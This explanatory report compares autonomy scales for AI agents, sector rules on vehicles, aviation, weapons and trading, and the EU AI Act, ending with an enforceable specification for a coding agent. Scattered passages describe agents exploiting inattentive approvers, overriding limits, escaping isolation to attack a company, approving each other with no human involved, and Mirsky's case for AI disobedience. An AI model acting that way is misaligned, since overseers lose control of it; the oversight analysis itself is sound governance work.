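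Redesign also has to cover what happens after someone notices a problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 cases of failure between people and agents. In 60 of them, nobody had a chance to intervene in time. In another 42, someone recognised the problem and tried to stop the agent or hand the task over, but did not regain control. More attentive supervisors would not have prevented those 42 failures. The 695 are collected cases, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

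For routine commands, the evidence favours handing most of the checking to software and keeping people for plans, results and a few serious decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But this arrangement puts the supervisor in the position Bainbridge described, with less practice and harder problems, because the software handles the easy cases. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) therefore proposes that supervisors regularly do the work without AI and rotate between tasks. In the invented team, the engineer might repair one fault a week by hand, though her manager may find this hard to justify while the agents are doing well.

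## What do levels of autonomy specify, and what do they leave out?

A company that lets software do most of the checking has to specify how much an agent may do before a person steps in. Many use a level of autonomy, a number on a scale that runs from full human control to none. But different scales measure different things, and people can have very different powers over two agents with the same number.

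### Ten levels for an underwater robot

Sheridan and his colleague William Verplank published the best-known scale in 1978, in a report on underwater machines that people steer from a distance. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reprints a later version while arguing against it. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help |
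| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

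The steps between levels are not equal. Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the human doesn't respond. Suppose the invented team's coding agent finishes a repair while the engineer is asleep. At level 5 the repair waits for her approval, and at level 6 it goes live when the veto period ends. From level 7 to level 9, she cannot stop an action beforehand, and the levels differ only in what she learns afterwards. Averaging the levels is therefore meaningless, and a system that asks permission for half its actions and hides the other half cannot be described as "level 7".

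Sheridan himself wrote in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected.

### A level for each part of the job

Most of the ten levels concern choosing and acting, and the scale barely covers how anyone finds out what is going on. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a separate level of automation to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A designer can then ask how automating each function would affect people's workload, situation awareness, complacency and skills, how reliable the automation is, and what the consequences of a wrong action would be.

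The yen repair in the invented team would have this profile:

| Function | What happened | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | The engineer reported the wrong receipts, and the coding agent chose which code to read | High |
| Analyse it | The agents worked out the cause and judged whether the repair had succeeded | High |
| Decide | The engineer approved the one change on offer | Medium |
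| Act | The release tool installed the change on the servers | High |

The whole process would count as level 5 on the ten-level scale, because nothing went live without approval. The profile also shows that the engineer based her decision on an analysis she had no part in, a weakness that the level doesn't capture. Giving her more say over the decision would hardly have helped, because if the agent had offered her three repairs instead of one, all three would have rested on the same mistaken idea of what the function was for.

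The four functions are also based on the assumption that people process information in stages, which real operators may not do. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with the researcher David Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often don't match what happens. For example, an engineer might decide to trust a change because of its title and only then look for information about it.

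### Levels defined by what the user can still do

Feng and colleagues define their five levels of autonomy by the user's role. They illustrate every level with the same request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and with the same model and tools.

| Level and user's role | How the agent works | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | Suggests searches and summarises reports on request | Plan and direct all the work |
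| L2, collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share alongside the user | Edit the plan and the results, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3, consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Request changes, pause the agent or have it repeat a step |
| L4, approver | Works alone until it is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action | Choose in advance which actions need approval, then approve or reject them |
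| L5, observer | Does everything and finds its own way round obstacles | Read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch |

The user loses the most control between L2 and L3, because at L3 she may no longer be able to edit the work or take it over. At L4 she can still see the plan, but the agent doesn't ask for her opinion of it. An L3 agent might ask what kind of report she wants, while an L4 agent chooses a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm.

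Feng and colleagues consider L4 suitable for work with many low-stakes decisions, but they warn that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive approver to get risky actions approved. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are work so complex that a person would make the result worse, and closed environments where the agent's actions have no effect outside them.

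Each level combines features that a designer could separate. A coding agent that works alone all night and lets the engineer rewrite anything in the morning needs as little attention as an L4 agent, but gives the engineer one of the main powers of an L2 user. These combinations can also change when other people adopt the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts the five levels but drops the off-switch from its definition of L5, so that the user can only monitor.

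### Certificates and the problem of measurement

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make levels useful to outsiders. A certificate would be a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, instructions, tools and environment. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body, which might be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require renewal, though a small change might get a quicker review.

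Other developers could read an agent's certificate before connecting their own agents to it. A system of only L1 agents would stand idle because they would all be waiting for instructions, and a system of only L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. Evaluators could also examine the difference between two levels more closely. If an L4 agent fails to earn money by itself but needs only one click from its user to succeed, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent that succeeds alone, even though the L5 agent may seem more dangerous.

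The proposed test is less convincing. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, but their test partly measures capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as L5. Otherwise, a user gives it the kind of help typical of L4, then L3 and so on, until it reaches that rate. Suppose the required rate is 80 per cent, and an agent scores 60 per cent alone, 75 with approvals (L4) and 85 with advice (L3). It counts as L3. If the developer then swaps in a better model that scores 82 per cent alone, the agent becomes L5, although its controls have not changed. An agent that runs unattended and fails half its tasks might also get a low level, even though nobody is supervising it.

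A cheaper method is to read the agent's code. In 2025, Peter Cihon and colleagues proposed that evaluators score the program that connects a model to its tools on how much the agent can affect and how much oversight the program provides for. The agent doesn't have to run, so it can't cause harm during the test. Feng and colleagues accept this as a first check but object that code doesn't capture how the agent and user interact. Someone inspecting the invented team's code could confirm that an approval step exists, but not that the engineer understands what she approves. The inspector might also miss a permission set in the database instead of the code.

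### One agent, several ratings

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale from A.0 (no autonomy) to A.5 (full autonomy). It also rates agents on three other dimensions: efficacy (how much an agent can affect its environment, and how much that environment matters), the complexity of their goals, and generality. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both rated A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo's efficacy is rated 1, because it can only move stones in a simulated game, while Claude's is rated 3, because it can operate a computer. The driverless taxi Waymo has higher autonomy and efficacy than Claude but lower generality. The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of systems that are now old, but they show why the autonomy level alone is a poor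 guide to risk.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. The framework gives each system two levels. The capability level, C1 to C5, describes what the system can do. The allowed level, A1 to A5, describes what the company permits, from "hands on" through "eyes on" to "mind off", and cannot exceed the capability level. Reviewers lower the allowed level until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the system needs a new design.

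The company reports running two systems one level below the ceiling. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable of C4 but runs at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is capable of C3 but runs at A2, where it only gives advice, because its conclusions are hard to check against an independent record and wrongly sized equipment cannot be corrected once it is down a well.

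Separating what an agent can do from what it may do prevents the common mistake of giving a system more freedom simply because a new model is better. But the framework depends heavily on reversibility, which can mislead. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes to a repository as reversible. In the invented team, restoring the old code was easy, but it recovered none of the undercharged payments. The paper also leaves for future work whether different reviewers would assign the same levels.

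*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) bases its scale on who controls the program. At the lowest level, the program only displays or processes a model's answer. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between two paths, picks a tool and its settings, and decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

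The invented team's coding agent can run the code it writes, but every change needs the engineer's approval before release. Its ratings would be roughly these:

| Scale | What the scale rates | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who decides and acts | 5 out of 10 |
| Feng and colleagues | The user's role | L4, approver |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Independence from the person in charge | A.3, intermediate |
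| Zheng and colleagues | Permission, separately from capability | A3 allowed, C4 capable |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Who controls the program | Fully autonomous |

A manager who reads "level 3" in one report and "fully autonomous" in another could easily think they describe different agents.

### When every agent has an approver and no person approves anything

Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request, and that can be another AI system. Suppose the invented team adds a monitoring agent, which asks the coding agent to repair any fault it detects and approves each repair. The coding agent asks the testing agent for tests and approves its plan. The testing agent asks the monitoring agent to make test purchases and approves each one. Each agent has an approver, so each could hold an L4 certificate, yet together they could run the payment service for a month without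 a person approving anything. For the people in the company, the whole system is at L5, or beyond it if nobody installed an off-switch.

A system can also have less autonomy than its parts. Three L5 agents might work together on a sealed network and accept no instructions once they start. If their joint proposal takes effect only when an engineer signs it, she is the approver for the whole system. The components' levels therefore set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the system's level.

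Similarly, agents can have a higher capability level together than each has alone. In ExxonMobil's data system, each specialised agent is at C3. One finds gaps, another reads logs to work out the cause, and another runs the repair. When a supervising agent coordinates them, they can carry out the request "find and fix data gaps", which is C4 work. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reviewers should assess the combined system instead of each agent separately.

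The same applies to autonomy. The invented team could rate the whole service separately, count only people as users, and record the name of the person behind each approval. In the circle of three agents, no person would be behind the approvals.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. They collected claims about agents from products, surveys, case studies and news reports, and considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values. They expect both benefits and risks to grow for some values, such as efficiency, and conclude that autonomy magnifies the risks for privacy, safety and security.

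"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues against the top level of autonomy, at which an agent writes and runs its own code. At the lower levels, developers decide what code can run, so they can, for example, block an agent from contacting outsiders. A fully autonomous agent may find a way to do so that no developer foresaw, or override a limit that people set. The paper finds no clear benefit that justifies this risk, and favors semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. It also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

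The paper describes "fully autonomous" agents in two ways. The scale puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include ordinary coding agents. Elsewhere the paper refers to code "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude an agent whose code runs on an isolated machine. The narrower definition is more reasonable, but it shifts the dispute to whether the isolation works, and a developer can be wrong about that. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face when they were supposed to be isolated.

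Mitchell and colleagues discuss supporters of full autonomy, who hope it would help people understand human intelligence or make up for human error. Some also think that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can) would have to be fully autonomous, and that it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that even such a system should leave people some control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its aims are robustly aligned with people's and its capabilities are significantly limited.

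Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* for giving artificial teammates more freedom, including the freedom to refuse. A guide dog learns to disobey an order to cross in front of a car. An agent could similarly compare an instruction with its standing goals, work out what the person is trying to do, and propose an alternative or, if necessary, override the instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. Mitchell and her colleagues see an agent that breaks its limits as the danger. The two positions could be reconciled by showing beforehand that the robot would break the fence only in a real emergency, but a list of reasoning steps does not show that.

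The case against full autonomy seems strong for agents that can reach the outside world, where the possible losses are large and the paper's critics mostly offer hopes. It gives weaker support to the semi-autonomous alternative. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, yet they approved most of the dangerous ones. The people who caught the missile error had a second source of information to compare with the first, which those testers lacked.

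### What a single number hides

A level also doesn't reflect changes in the context of an agent's work. According to Manheim and Homewood, Tsamados and colleagues accept this criticism. Suppose the invented service has handled only dollars and euros, and the company then opens in Japan. The coding agent has the same model, tools and approver, so its level stays the same on every scale. But its work has become more dangerous, because neither the agent nor the engineer has dealt with a currency without cents.

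Manheim and Homewood argue that levels neglect the work of making sense of a situation. This is a fair criticism of Sheridan and Verplank's list, but it applies less to the version with four functions, which gives analysis its own level. Even there, the level specifies who does the analysis, but not whether anyone understands the result. Tsamados and colleagues define operational human control by whether people keep a system working well and safe, ethical and legal while it is in use, and no division of labour can guarantee that they will.

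In a 2013 list of myths about autonomous systems, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues object that "autonomy" mixes two ideas, managing without help and being free from outside direction. In 2012, an American defence advisory board called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning development, in a report that Shneiderman quotes. If engineers treat each higher level as progress, they may neglect the parts that connect the machine to people. The roboticist Robin Murphy half-seriously proposed a law that every robot falls short of its intended autonomy, which leaves a gap in its coordination with people. For example, a team that plans for L5 might not build a way for the agent to ask for help, and then find that the agent needs it.

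Shneiderman shares the National Academies' view that more automation need not mean less human control. To illustrate it, he compares four ways of giving a hospital patient pain relief:

- A drip that delivers a fixed dose has little automation and gives the patient little control.
- A machine that chooses doses from sensor readings has more automation, but it cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
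- A trigger that the patient squeezes gives her control, with a lockout of 6 to 10 minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
- A combined design lets her ask for more, uses sensors and machine learning to set a suitable dose, and explains any refusal. Staff in a control centre watch over hundreds of such pumps.

Shneiderman proposes the combined design but gives no results for it. It still illustrates how the patient can have more control over her pain while the machine does more automatically. A phone camera similarly sets the focus and exposure by itself but lets the user tap the part of the picture that should be sharp.

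Shneiderman allows that automation and human control can conflict. An airbag has to act before anyone could decide, so it is highly automated and leaves people little control. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that relied on a single sensor, and its designers didn't describe the system in the manual or train pilots to switch it off. Whether automation reduces control therefore depends on which outcome a person wants to control, and on whether she has the time and means to change what the machine does. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of automation and human control but does not supply them.

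His argument also shows a limit in Feng and colleagues' levels. The levels measure how little an agent needs its user, but each higher level also removes some of the user's powers. An agent can need its user less without her losing those powers. A team could let its agent work alone for eight hours and still let the engineer pause it, edit its plan and take over.

### What levels are still good for

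Autonomy levels are most useful for quickly sorting many systems. A large company may have hundreds of proposed agents, and its lawyers, engineers and managers need shared terms to decide which ones to examine closely. ExxonMobil designed its five allowed levels for such a group, and expects most of its applications to stay at A1 to A3. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* requires stricter controls as autonomy rises. Such a rule only has to be roughly right, because its purpose is to direct attention.

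Levels can also help people notice a change in control. If the invented team's coding agent stops asking before each release and instead allows ten minutes for a veto, it moves from level 5 to level 6 on the oldest scale. That change should prompt someone to ask who will be available to use the veto. Similarly, a developer who has chosen L2 knows that the user needs a way to take over from the agent, which is easy to forget when the agent works well.

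A decision about a particular system requires more information than its level of autonomy. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, draws on recent international standards to argue that higher autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time. A team can test each of these abilities in a drill. Whatever the agent's level, the invented team's manager lacks effective control if she has the authority to stop a bad release but cannot do so before it reaches everyone.

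## How do regulated sectors limit autonomy?

Regulators of vehicles, aircraft, weapons and financial markets limited automatic systems before companies had AI agents. Their rules differ on where a system may act, what a person must be able to do, what happens when the system cannot continue, and who may increase its autonomy.

| | Where it may act | What a person must be able to do | When it cannot continue | Who may widen its autonomy |
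|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated vehicles (EU) | In conditions the manufacturer has stated and the vehicle can recognise | Order it to stop | It stops in the safest possible place | The manufacturer, with official approval |
| AI in aviation (EU guidance) | In a declared operating domain | Understand, override and recover | A person takes over, though guidance for the highest level is still a draft | The aviation authority, on new evidence |
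| Autonomous weapons (US) | Within the time, area and other limits the commander intends | Exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | It breaks off the attack or asks the operator | Senior defence officials |
| Trading programs (EU) | Within preset limits on prices, volumes and messages | Cancel all open orders at once | After too many repetitions, it stays off until a designated employee restarts it | Someone whom senior management has designated |

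### Driving

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the best-known levels of driving automation. At level 0 the driver does everything, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency help. A level 1 system either steers or controls the speed. A level 2 system does both, but the driver must watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot was operating as a level 2 system in the Delray Beach crash. At level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must take over when it asks. A level 4 system can bring the vehicle to safety without anyone's help. A level 5 system does the same, without limits on where the vehicle can drive.

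Below level 5, a system's automation level doesn't specify where it can drive, so regulators also require an operating domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles in a predefined area. In its original wording, the manufacturer sets the operating conditions, which include rain, fog, light, time of day and type of road. The vehicle must recognise these conditions, anticipate when it is about to leave them, and stop when it reaches the boundary, none of which was required of Autopilot.

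Under the regulation, the operator never drives the vehicle and has only a few commands. From on board or at a distance, the operator may switch the system on or off, order a stop, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while standing still. After an emergency stop, the operator may have the vehicle move to a better place at up to 6 km/h. A vehicle that also has a driver's seat may switch between automatic and manual driving only at a standstill, so nobody has to take the wheel of a moving vehicle without warning.

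When a vehicle cannot continue, it must reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², a rate that stops it from 50 km/h in about 24 metres. It may set off again only after the system's own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

An analysis from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) shows that SAE's standard leaves this fallback state ambiguous. It could mean the best state the automated system can reach given its own limitations, or the best state the rest of the vehicle and the road would allow. If a car's software can only stop in its lane, stopping there beside an empty hard shoulder satisfies the first reading but not the second. The first reading therefore requires less of developers who build less capable software.

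The UN's new rules for automated driving are similarly flexible. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot as possible end states. The rules also allow some driving features to rely on a person to take over, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), a summary by a vehicle security company. The system must first verify that this person is ready, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if nobody responds.

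A UN forum of vehicle regulators adopted these rules on 24 June 2026, in two texts with the same technical requirements. One is a global technical regulation, which does not bind drivers or manufacturers by itself. Each country decides through its own process whether to incorporate it, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). The other, UN Regulation No. 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals. It cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object, and objections from more than a fifth would block it. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had forecast a wait of about a month.

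The UN rules require an automated system to drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, but they contain few tests with a fixed pass mark. Japan's representative, whose remarks appear in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), explained that the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for its stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that it sets no numerical performance requirements. For example, the draft requires that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". This approach lets regulators assess very different designs, but it makes them depend heavily on the manufacturer's account of the dangers. With fixed tests, an inspector could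 fail a vehicle without having to find a flaw in the safety case.

Regulators can also widen autonomy for one use at a time. In March 2026, the EU removed its limit on the number of vehicles it would approve for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself in a prepared car park (Connected Automated Driving, *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment*, 2026). According to the amendment's recitals, reproduced by Europalov, the EU first had to add safety requirements and test scenarios suited to parking areas and very low speeds. The change did not give driverless shuttles on public roads the same freedom.

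### Aviation

EU regulators have gone less far with AI in aircraft. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA (2026), the EU's aviation safety agency, describes four levels. At level 0, AI collects and analyses information that does not feed into decisions. At level 1, it assists a person, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller. At level 2, it decides or acts automatically under human oversight. At level 3, it may operate with little or no real-time human intervention.

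The agency is still writing the rules for these levels. Its November 2025 proposal covers levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace (2025), and a second proposal is meant to add the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. Level 3 covers operations in which the human user is somewhere else or not present at all. It has only draft guidance, on which EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. Meanwhile, EASA applies its earlier guidance to individual projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a product that the ordinary rules do not fit.

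EASA's conference paper warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests authorities ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations, and what the system should not be used for. These questions have no thresholds attached, so two authorities could get the same answers and reach different decisions.

The paper is more definite about AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs approval to a standard that matches the risk. Under this rule, the invented team's coding agent would need approval if it worked on aircraft software, because its work was not always checked independently. The tests of its yen repair, for example, were not independent.

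### Weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone activates it, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack. In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level varies between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. The right level does vary in this way, but the flexible wording also makes the requirement hard to fail.

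Other parts of the directive are easier to check. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle loses contact, it must not choose new targets by itself. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need.

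Many governments want international limits on autonomous weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution to continue talks on them, and three voted against. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict. The committee would restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation, much like an operating domain. The main negotiations take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement.

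Schraagen argues in *Bounded Autonomy* that discussing how people limit a weapon would be more useful than discussing whether it is autonomous. Under the American definition, ship defences from the 1970s that contain no AI are autonomous. David Kaber's stricter definition requires a system to cope with its environment, work independently and set its own goals, and no current weapon does all three.

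Schraagen's alternative borrows from Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people reason sensibly but only within a simplified picture of the world. A system with bounded autonomy acts by itself only within a simplified model of its surroundings. Schraagen separates "platform autonomy", the weapon's ability to select and attack targets, from "mission autonomy", the choice of what the weapon should do and within what constraints, which he assigns to people. For example, a ship's defensive gun fires at anything that approaches within certain limits of speed and angle, but operators set those limits and switch the gun on.

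The distinction draws attention to the hundreds of people who may plan and design a mission before a weapon fires. But every weapon has programmed limits, so these limits do not show that people have enough control. Schraagen acknowledges that ship defences will also destroy friendly targets that match their criteria.

In a similar case during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot missile battery's computer classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed both airmen. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the criteria for recognising such missiles were very broad. People had set the system's limits and approved the launch, but the system did not distinguish an allied aircraft from a missile.

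### Trading

The EU sets unusually exact rules for trading programs in Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders in every market. It must also know which program and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so it can stop one program without stopping the others. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch a trading strategy off until a designated employee switches it on again.

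A kill function cannot reverse completed trades, so both EU and US rules also require checks before an order reaches the market. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a market to automatically block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with limited exceptions, so that a client cannot loosen them. The broker's chief executive must certify the checks every year.

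The American broker Knight Capital had a $2 million limit on one of its accounts, but no automatic control blocked further orders when the account exceeded it. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers in the summer of 2012. On the eighth, incoming orders activated an old function that kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. In 45 minutes Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212. The unwanted shares collected in the account with the limit, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight's systems had sent 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but the firm did not use such emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

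Knight's staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. The invented team's standard fallback is also to restore the previous version, and this would be just as dangerous if that version could not handle current payments.

US exchanges can also stop the whole stock market. They pause trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, pause it again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. They used the first pause four times in March 2020. But people may change their behaviour when they expect a stop. In January 2016, China introduced a similar rule with thresholds of 5 and 7 per cent. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, and the regulator suspended the rule, partly because investors had rushed to sell as prices approached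 a threshold.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to many sectors. Article 14 requires providers of AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to carry out.

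The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

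Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

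Article 14 names automation bias, which is unusual for a law, but it requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and might have done so despite knowing about automation bias. A company could give its overseers an hour's training on the subject without measuring how many errors they catch. The Act would let a provider go further by planting known errors to test whether overseers catch them, but Article 14 doesn't specify such a test.

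The Act also makes it harder for a company to quietly widen a system's use. A company takes on a provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or if it changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk. The invented team's coding agent is probably not high-risk if it only repairs software, but it probably would be if the company had it decide which customers get credit. The company could not then treat the change as an ordinary update.

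None of these duties for high-risk systems apply yet. An amending law of 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. For aircraft and road vehicles, the EU instead takes the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. EASA's proposal of November 2025 is part of that work.

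### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary. It advises organisations to assess an agent's risks before deployment and use that assessment to limit the agent's tools, data and autonomy. It also advises them to have people approve important steps, particularly high-stakes or irreversible ones. Organisations are further advised to launch agents gradually, monitor them continuously and have ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline.

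The framework addresses automation bias more practically than Article 14 because it recommends that organisations audit whether human oversight still works. But organisations choose their own checkpoints and limits, so the hypothetical team could follow the framework by requiring approval for every release, as it already did before the yen repair.

### Which of these limits suit general-purpose agents?

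Trading firms can stop a program without knowing why it went wrong, and a team with AI agents can do the same. If the invented team's payment system records which agent ordered each refund, the manager could cancel one agent's pending refunds without affecting the other agents' refunds. The system could also switch an agent off after 20 refunds and keep it off until a named person switches it on again. As at Knight, these limits work only if software enforces them before the money leaves.

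Numerical limits work well in trading because every order has a price and a quantity. A payment system can likewise reject a refund that is too large. A command to run a script has no comparable number, and a short script can do more damage than a long one. A person or another model has to judge what the script would do.

The restrictions on leaving a fallback state also suit agents. The invented team could keep a halted agent switched off until someone other than the agent confirms that the cause of the halt is gone.

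A safe fallback state is harder to define for some systems than for others. A shuttle is usually safe when it stops, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and an agent that stops after correcting prices on half the servers leaves customers paying two different prices. For many jobs, an agent therefore needs a safe way to finish or undo its work as well as a stop function.

Operating domains depend most on a narrow, well-described environment. A vehicle can detect fog and recognise a motorway, but the coding agent in the yen repair had no way to detect the condition that mattered, which was whether other code relied on an old error. An agent with a web browser and a command line may also meet situations that nobody listed, while a shuttle keeps to its route. The UN's comparison with a competent human driver is equally hard to apply to AI agents. Regulators have long records of how people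 drive, but there is no similar record for an agent that both repairs code and negotiates with suppliers.

A company can limit an agent to a narrower environment than the agent is able to work in. EU rules let a shuttle drive itself in a predefined area without requiring it to handle every road in Europe. Similarly, a general-purpose agent can be limited to one folder and one test server, which its owner can describe much more fully than the internet.

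## How can a limit on autonomy be written so that it can be enforced?

An owner who confines an agent to one folder and one test server still has to decide how much the agent may do there and who answers when it gets stuck. The invented team could write this specification for its coding agent:

| Entry | What the team writes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Repair faults in receipts that an engineer has reported | The agent may treat any improvement to the service as its job |
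| Permitted actions | Read all the code, edit the receipts folder, run tests on the test server and propose changes | The agent can do whatever its account happens to allow |
| Operating domain | Functions that only the receipt code uses, for payments in dollars, euros and yen | The agent can change shared code, as it did in the yen repair |
| Quantity limits | At most 10 proposed changes a day, 200 changed lines in each and 2 hours per fault | The agent may produce more than the engineer can read, or work on one fault all night |
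| Human role and response time | The engineer answers within one working day, and silence counts as a rejection | Changes wait with nobody responsible, or somebody treats silence as consent |
| Handover triggers | A repair needs code outside the domain, or the same test fails three times | The agent keeps looking for a way to finish alone |
| Fallback state | The agent's unfinished work stays on a separate branch, and its account loses write access | The agent may stop with half a repair in place |
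| Who may change the limit | The head of payments, in writing | An engineer in a hurry can loosen the limit, and so might the agent |
| Expiry date | 31 March, or earlier if the team replaces the model or accepts a new currency | The permission outlasts the reasons for it |

Under this specification, the limit on the operating domain would have stopped the yen repair. Before each edit, a program lists all the code that uses the function being edited. It would have found the charging code, blocked the edit and handed the job to the engineer. She might still have missed the old workaround, but she would have known that the repair involved charges.

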